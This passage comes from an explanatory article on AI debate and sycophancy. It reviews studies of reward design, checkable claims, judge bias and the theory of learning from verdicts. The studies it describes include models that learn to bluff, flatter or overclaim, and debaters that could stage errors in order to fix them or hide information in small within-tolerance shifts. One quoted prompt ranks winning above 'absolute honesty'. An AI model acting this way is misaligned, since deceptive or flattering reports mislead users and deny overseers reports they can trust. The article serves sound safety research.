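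One composite reward gave weighted credit for a correct answer, the right format, and an internal debate between voices such as "Curious" and "Sceptical". A program counted the distinct voices and gave credit if an earlier voice returned. A plain reward for correctness did better. Averaged over five models, it raised accuracy with the other players present from about 52% to 61%, compared with 57% for the composite reward. A model can produce several voices without reasoning more carefully, so the composite reward may have partly rewarded the appearance of debate.

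However, the models were still about five percentage points less accurate with the other players than alone, whichever reward the researchers used. The untrained models fell from about 57% alone to 52%, and those trained on correctness fell from 66% to 61%. Training on correctness therefore made the models better at the questions but not noticeably less vulnerable to pressure.

Models trained without the other players usually lost more accuracy when those players appeared. Training a model only on questions it had initially got wrong also made it easier to sway, perhaps because keeping the original answer never earns a reward on such questions.

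Developers could base rewards on how a model's answer changes during a discussion. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, used such a reward to train a small network that decides which earlier responses each model should read. This training doesn't alter the models themselves. The network loses 2*a* when a model goes from right to wrong and gains 2*a* when it goes from wrong to right, where *a* sets the size of the reward. If the answer stays right, the network earns *a* for withholding a response. If the answer stays wrong, the network loses *a*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of models.

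The method beat ordinary debate by 1.2 to 2.7 points on three tests, but each test had only 100 questions, and the results varied by similar amounts from run to run. Replacing the different values with +1 or −1 lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on those values.

This reward would be risky for training the debaters themselves. A debater would earn 2*a* for starting with the wrong answer and then correcting it, but only *a* for starting with the right answer and keeping it, so debaters could learn to make mistakes in order to fix them. Self-debate training avoids this because the model's first answer has its own reward for being correct.

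Of these experiments, only the quiz measured something close to sycophancy, and only towards other debaters. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded harmful and useful changes of answer but didn't test what caused them, and Ye and colleagues reported accuracy and cost. None of the experiments included a judge who wanted to hear a particular answer.

### Why hold a debate if the answer is known?

If a program can check the final answer, a developer can train on that check directly. In the Gemini experiment described earlier, this worked better than debate. The objection is correct for such questions, but it doesn't account for the many debates in which parts of the argument can be checked even though the conclusion can't. For example, whether a sales forecast is sound depends partly on judgements about the market, but whether two lines of its spreadsheet include the same customers can be checked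 without them.

Sam Bowman, an AI safety researcher, described a form of debate based on this idea in a talk from around the end of 2023, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debaters must support their factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. The judge reports a confidence level, and the debaters' rewards depend on it. If neither side makes a complete case, the judge should stay at 50–50, even if one debater clearly argued better. This leaves some questions unresolved but reduces confident mistakes.

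Bowman's group first tried the protocol with people in every role. The debaters could read a long story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. Judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy and were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. So they were unsure on more than half of the questions they got wrong.

A check establishes only part of what a judge needs to know:

| Claim | Check | What could still be wrong |
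|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search the source for the exact words | The context may change their meaning |
| Calculation | Repeat it | The inputs may be wrong |
| Code | Run it | The tests may miss the fault |
| Citation | Find the source and read the passage | Better sources may contradict it |

Quotations are the easiest to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used a program to check whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and mark it as verified or unverified for the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used a similar system and told the judge not to trust unverified quotations. Such a program would catch invented sentences, but it would also verify quotations taken out of context, such as "the forecast is sound" from a report that said "nobody believes the forecast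 is sound".

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended this to evidence from outside sources. Debaters marked verified evidence and linked to its source, and their instructions set deductions for unverified evidence and for citing the same evidence in every round. The instructions also told debaters to use the judge's persona to their advantage and to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". A debater following these instructions would choose the verified facts that the judge would most like to hear.

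The more recent experiments that trained debaters on mathematics did not use such tools. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, no participant could run code, search or use a calculator. The judge had instructions to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the proposer might have made the result up.

Simple checks could have prevented some of the bluffing in that study. An exact text search would expose the critics' invented quotations, and a calculator could disprove their false claims of arithmetic errors. Checks might also help honest critics, such as those trained on known answers, convince the judge, who may accept a calculator's result more readily than an argument.

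How much a check adds depends on what the judge can already see. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a verified quotation would add little, but running the code could reveal an error the judge had missed.

### Making the checks count

If a claim is only marked as false, the judge can still ignore the mark. A developer could instead move a fixed part of the reward to the opponent whenever a debater's claim fails a check, which keeps the reward constant-sum.

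Suppose a debater loses 0.2 to the opponent for each failed claim. With the judge who leans towards F, T's defender starts with 0.45. If F's defender makes one false checkable claim in every two debates and T's defender makes none, T's defender gains an average of 0.1 and ends up with 0.55. Defending T now scores higher than defending F, although the judge's opinion hasn't changed. This holds as long as F's defender makes a false claim in more than a quarter of the debates.

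F's defender can respond by avoiding anything a program could check. It might say that the growth assumption "reflects a strong team" and never mention the customer figures. The transfer then has no effect. Bowman's rule of staying at 50–50 without evidence is meant to deal with such vague arguments, but it relies on the judge applying it to a conclusion they would like to accept.

### How true statements can mislead

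F's defender could also make only true claims, such as that the spreadsheet's columns add up, that revenue grew in each of the last three years, and that the estimate of the market's size comes from a real government report. Each claim would pass a check, but none addresses whether the forecast counts returning customers twice.

A fact should change the judge's mind only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. A forecast's columns would add up whether or not the forecast was sound, so the fact that they add up should leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the judge instead treats each reassuring fact like this as slightly favourable and multiplies the odds by 1.2. No single update looks like a serious mistake, but five of them multiply the odds by about 2.5, which moves a judge from 50% to 71% confidence that the forecast is sound.

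Leaving facts out has a similar effect. If sales missed their target in seven of the last ten months, a debater can accurately report only the other three. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this problem in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can only ask questions. When people played both roles, many of the judge's errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Bowman reports that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with two opposing debaters, who can each bring up what the other leaves out.

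*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom mathematically. A debater can often win with many different sets of acceptable claims, so it can choose one that also serves another purpose. In the protocol the paper analyses, one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and the other can challenge any report. The verifier rejects a challenged report only if the error exceeds a tolerance. If the tolerance is two percentage points, a debater can shift every report by one point and pass every check. These shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

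The proposed remedy is to compare reports over many rounds, because a consistent one-point shift shows up in the average even when each report is acceptable. The analysis covers how much information reaches the verifier, not whether people form false beliefs as a result, and the verdict can still be correct. But the analysis shows why checking claims one at a time can miss a pattern across them.

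An opponent can point out that a fact is irrelevant or that three good months are not typical. The judge loses this protection if both debaters defend F, because checking their claims can't reveal an error that neither mentions. The developer could test every spreadsheet for duplicate customers, whether or not a debater asks for it, but such tests catch only mistakes that somebody has thought to look for.

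## Do the gains carry over to questions nobody can check?

Most experiments so far use mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, because researchers need known answers to measure whether a method works. Kenton and colleagues' gains in accuracy, for example, are all on mathematics problems. But people most need help supervising AI on questions without known answers, such as whether a policy is fair, how to handle a family conflict, or which line of research looks promising.

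A model could learn to be accurate where developers check and pleasing everywhere else. In the business plan example, checking a random tenth of the debates was enough to make the true answer worth defending, but only if the debaters couldn't tell which debates the developer would check. A debater can easily tell an equation from a request for advice, so it could learn to defend the truth on the equation and still tell the person asking for advice what they want to hear.

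### When only one of the answers can be checked

Sometimes a program can check one answer to a question but not the other. For example, a test can prove that software has a bug, but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models on a task like this. Each model read a short Python function and judged whether it was correct. Answering "correct" earned a reward of *b* without any check. A model that answered "buggy" also had to give an input that should make the function fail, and it earned *r* if the function did fail and nothing otherwise. Half of the functions were correct, and the researchers had planted a bug in each of the others by changing one spot.

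Calling a buggy function "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. If a successful bug report earns *r* and the model's reports succeed with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so honesty earns more than bluffing when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One model's reports succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

The prediction held up well. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Most runs that started well below 1 did, while some that started just below 1 recovered because practice improved the model's reports in time. In a related experiment with logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training. The classifier could still read the right answer from that activity after the model had started bluffing, so the model seems to have kept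 the information but stopped reporting it.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite problem. With a ratio of 3, the two models classified only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct.

In the business plan example, a program can confirm that two lines count the same customers, but not that the forecast is sound. A developer who rewards the praise on trust, but the criticism only when it is proven, will teach the model to flatter, unless the reward for a proven criticism is large enough to make up for failed attempts.

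### Does training on checkable answers reduce sycophancy elsewhere?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training. Two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after that stage.

| Type of question | What counts as sycophantic | OLMo 3, before | OLMo 3, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
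|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8 | 67.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | Siding with the user's stated views | 81.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice and subjective claims | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise | 87.9 | 86.8 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on checkable answers barely changed how the models gave advice, but it made OLMo 3 more likely to echo the user's opinions. Tülu 3 already echoed them 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Comparing a model before and after a whole training stage doesn't show which part of the stage caused a change, and the large increase in OLMo 3 could be specific to that model.

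*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OLMo model on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. When a user challenged the answer, the model gave it up 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training with verifiable rewards then left the rate about the same, so it didn't reverse the increase even on factual questions.

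Their experiments also show that a model can learn sycophancy from training data that contains no examples of it. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference examples had a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did a model give in wrongly. But in about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred responses and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. Training on that half produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%. Both good and bad habits can therefore carry over to situations that are missing from the data, and a developer can't predict this just by reading the examples.

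Some evidence, however, suggests that the gains may carry over. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-r1, a model trained to reason, with DeepSeek-v3, a general model from the same company, in free-form conversations where users pushed back over five turns. In debates, r1 held its assigned position for an average of 4.85 turns and v3 for 4.16. The reasoning model also resisted stereotypes for longer (2.72 turns against 1.99) and false assumptions for slightly longer (3.21 against 2.88). The models differ in several ways, so the gap may not come from rewards for checkable answers. When the prompt told both models not to be sycophantic, they held their debate positions for almost the same time, 3.91 and 3.88 turns.

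Reasoning before answering can reduce sycophancy even without further training. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning. All six models in the study were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer, though reasoning usually helped there too. When it didn't, the model often wrote a one-sided argument that ignored the trade-offs. In a debate, such an argument could be worse than bare agreement because it gives the judge reasons to believe the sycophantic answer.

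One reason for these mixed results may be that a user's claim changes a model's answer only if the claim's pull is stronger than the model's preference for its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately, in log-odds, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. For example, a model that prefers its own answer to a mathematics problem by 1 would switch if the user's claim had a pull of 2. If training raised that preference to 3, the model would stop switching, even though the claim's pull had not changed. The model would still switch in response to a claim with the same pull on a question of taste, where its preference was still only 0.5.

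Their measurements partly support this explanation. Claims in the prompt swayed every model before post-training, and post-training made the models firmer. But when the user objected to a model's answer by naming another, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as weakly held ones. All of these were multiple-choice questions, so the extension to questions of taste is a guess.

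On open research, models with similar overall ability can differ in honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) tested models on real requests from scientists and recorded how often they claimed more than their work supported. The rates ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same for overall quality, but Luna overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Opus in 32.6%. The results don't show what in the models' training caused the difference.

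Developers could instead use a classifier to detect flattery from inside the model, but they would need to train it on examples of sycophancy as well as factual statements with known answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), classifiers that recognised several other kinds of falsehood in Llama-3.3-70B failed on sycophantic lies. A classifier trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did work. Classifiers also transferred much better in models that had not been through post-training, which suggests that post-training separates sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood.

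### Which side do debaters choose on a moral question?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The researchers first asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a clear position on 300 questions. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those that at least one model answered inconsistently, leaving 145. The researchers acknowledge that a stable answer is only weak evidence of a belief.

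For each question, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. If the model had put duty above retribution, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend, with the goal of convincing this judge.

All four models abandoned their earlier positions much more often than when the prompt contained no information about the judge. The payoff table for the business plan predicts this choice, and the models made it without any debate training. They may have been following the instruction to win, but a debate reward gives them the same goal. Having an opponent didn't reliably discourage switching. The two OpenAI models changed sides more often in debates, while Claude and Gemini did so more often when they were the only adviser.

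The experiment doesn't show whether changing sides would have helped the debaters, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the person described.

The researchers also compared simultaneous and sequential debates. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. In sequential debates, the second debater could reply to the first one's argument in the same round, and had the last word. The debaters took turns going first, and the judge favoured whichever went second in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. A developer who can't check the answers can at least remove this advantage by using simultaneous debates.

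Models won more often when they defended their own earlier positions. Carro and colleagues take this to support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even without arguing better. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-chat rated models' arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when the models argued against their own positions. This also makes it doubtful that sincerity improved the arguments.

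### What can we conclude without a correct answer?

Nobody can tell how accurate the judge was in these debates, but a debater's inconsistency can still reveal errors. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, a debater that says yes to one judge and no to another must be wrong once, even if nobody knows which answer is right. If it does this on a fraction *f* of questions, at least *f*/2 of its answers to the two judges are wrong, so a debater that reverses itself on 40% of questions is wrong at least 20% of the time. If a question is purely about values and has no right answer, a reversal still shows that the debater's position depends on the judge.

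Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that applies a similar test to personal conflicts. It includes 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing the same conflict from both people's points of view. A model counts as sycophantic if it clears both storytellers of blame.

A model can pass these consistency tests and still be wrong. For example, a model that judges every forecast to be sound, no matter who asks, never contradicts itself. The tests also don't measure whether a debate brought the judge closer to the right answer, which is the main thing a developer wants to know.

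### Learning from verdicts alone

Without an answer key, debaters can learn only from the judge's verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner and colleagues treat this as online learning, which studies how many mistakes a learner makes as questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives one of two possible answers, and then both debaters argue. They don't know exactly how the judge decides, but they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one.

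Even a perfect judge's verdict can mislead if the critic is too agreeable. In one example, the same question comes up every round, and the proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the right answer, while the second lets the critic decide the verdict. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the critic agrees, the verdict confirms the mistake, and the proposer repeats it forever. If the critic objects whenever it can, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

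Opposition between debaters can also lead to more mistakes. Another example has one special question and any number of ordinary ones. The verdict on the special question always reveals the right answer, and the right answers to the ordinary questions are already known. On each ordinary question, the proposer wins only if it guesses which of two arguments will convince the judge. Cooperating debaters don't need to win those debates, and they make at most one mistake, on the special question.

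An opposed proposer can't avoid losing half of the ordinary debates in the worst case. The theory calls its strategy optimal if it never does worse than that, which is a weak standard because a proposer can meet it by guessing at random on the special question. If that question comes up every time, such a proposer is wrong half the time and never learns. But a proposer rewarded after every debate would lose whenever it got the special question wrong, so ordinary training should teach it the answer.

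A sycophantic judge makes the earlier result more worrying. That result was that *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *dk* mistakes, where *d* is the number needed with a perfect judge. Suppose the business plan has 40 possible flaws, at most one of them real, and the forecast is unsound if one is real. In each debate, each debater names one possible flaw, and the judge rules the forecast unsound only if one of them names the real flaw. The debaters can test all 40 in 20 debates, and if they alternate between answering "sound" and "unsound", they make 10 mistakes before they know the truth.

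Now suppose the judge may overlook the real flaw up to five times. To be sure of the answer, the debaters have to name every flaw six times. This takes 120 debates, in which they make 60 mistakes. If somebody instead gave the answer after each debate, but was wrong five times, a proposer that followed the majority of those answers would make at most 11 mistakes.

Here *d* is 10 and *k* is 5. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average. It runs 4*k* copies of the learner, answers by majority vote, and shows each verdict to just one of them, so the wrong verdicts can affect at most a quarter of the copies.

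If the judge has a steady bias, *k* keeps growing during training. If 1% of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, *k* is 100. With *d* = 10, the debaters could then make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, an error rate about ten times the judge's.

These figures are for the worst case, where the questions and the wrong verdicts come in whatever pattern does the most harm. Real models start out treating some flaws as more plausible than others, so they may need far fewer attempts. The theory also assumes that every question has a right answer and that a proposer defending that answer can always win if the judge makes no errors.

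### What could stand in for an answer key?

Some answers become known later. A developer could compare the sales forecast with the next year's sales, but a flawed forecast can come true by luck. Suppose unsound forecasts fail 70% of the time, and the defender of "unsound" wins whenever the forecast fails. That defender then wins 70% of the debates settled by sales, compared with 45% of those settled by the judge who prefers good news. If sales settle a share *q* of the debates, defending the truth pays when

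0.70*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) > 0.5

which means that *q* must exceed 0.2. So the developer would need results for just over a fifth of the debates, compared with about a tenth if the check were perfect. The developer would also have to wait a year to give the reward, and the author might change the business because of the debate. Questions about values may never get an answer in this way.

A panel of experts can answer sooner and can also assess advice. If the experts don't know what the author hopes to hear, they have less reason to flatter. But they may share the assumptions of their profession, and their time is expensive. The advice benchmark Yang and colleagues used relies on a cheaper panel, the Reddit users who voted on who was in the wrong. When a model disagrees with them, it may be flattering the user or judging the conflict better than they did.

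Developers could also replace the panel with many answers from a model, as Mytsyk and colleagues did by rewarding answers that were more common than predicted. They cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' (2026) warning that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions. The reward used by Mytsyk and colleagues also needs a fixed set of possible answers, which a request for advice doesn't have.

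Planted errors give the developer a known answer without waiting or asking a panel. The developer takes a plan that seems sound, adds the double counting, and rewards a critic for finding it. However, the original plan may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, and the developer would then penalise a critic for a correct objection. Critics might also learn to spot signs of tampering, such as one figure that doesn't fit the rest, and still miss the mistakes people make naturally. The experiment with buggy programs showed that too large a reward for finding errors can make a model report errors that don't exist, so the training data also needs plenty of sound plans. A developer can plant a false fact in a moral argument, but would have to decide which values are right before planting a wrong value judgement.
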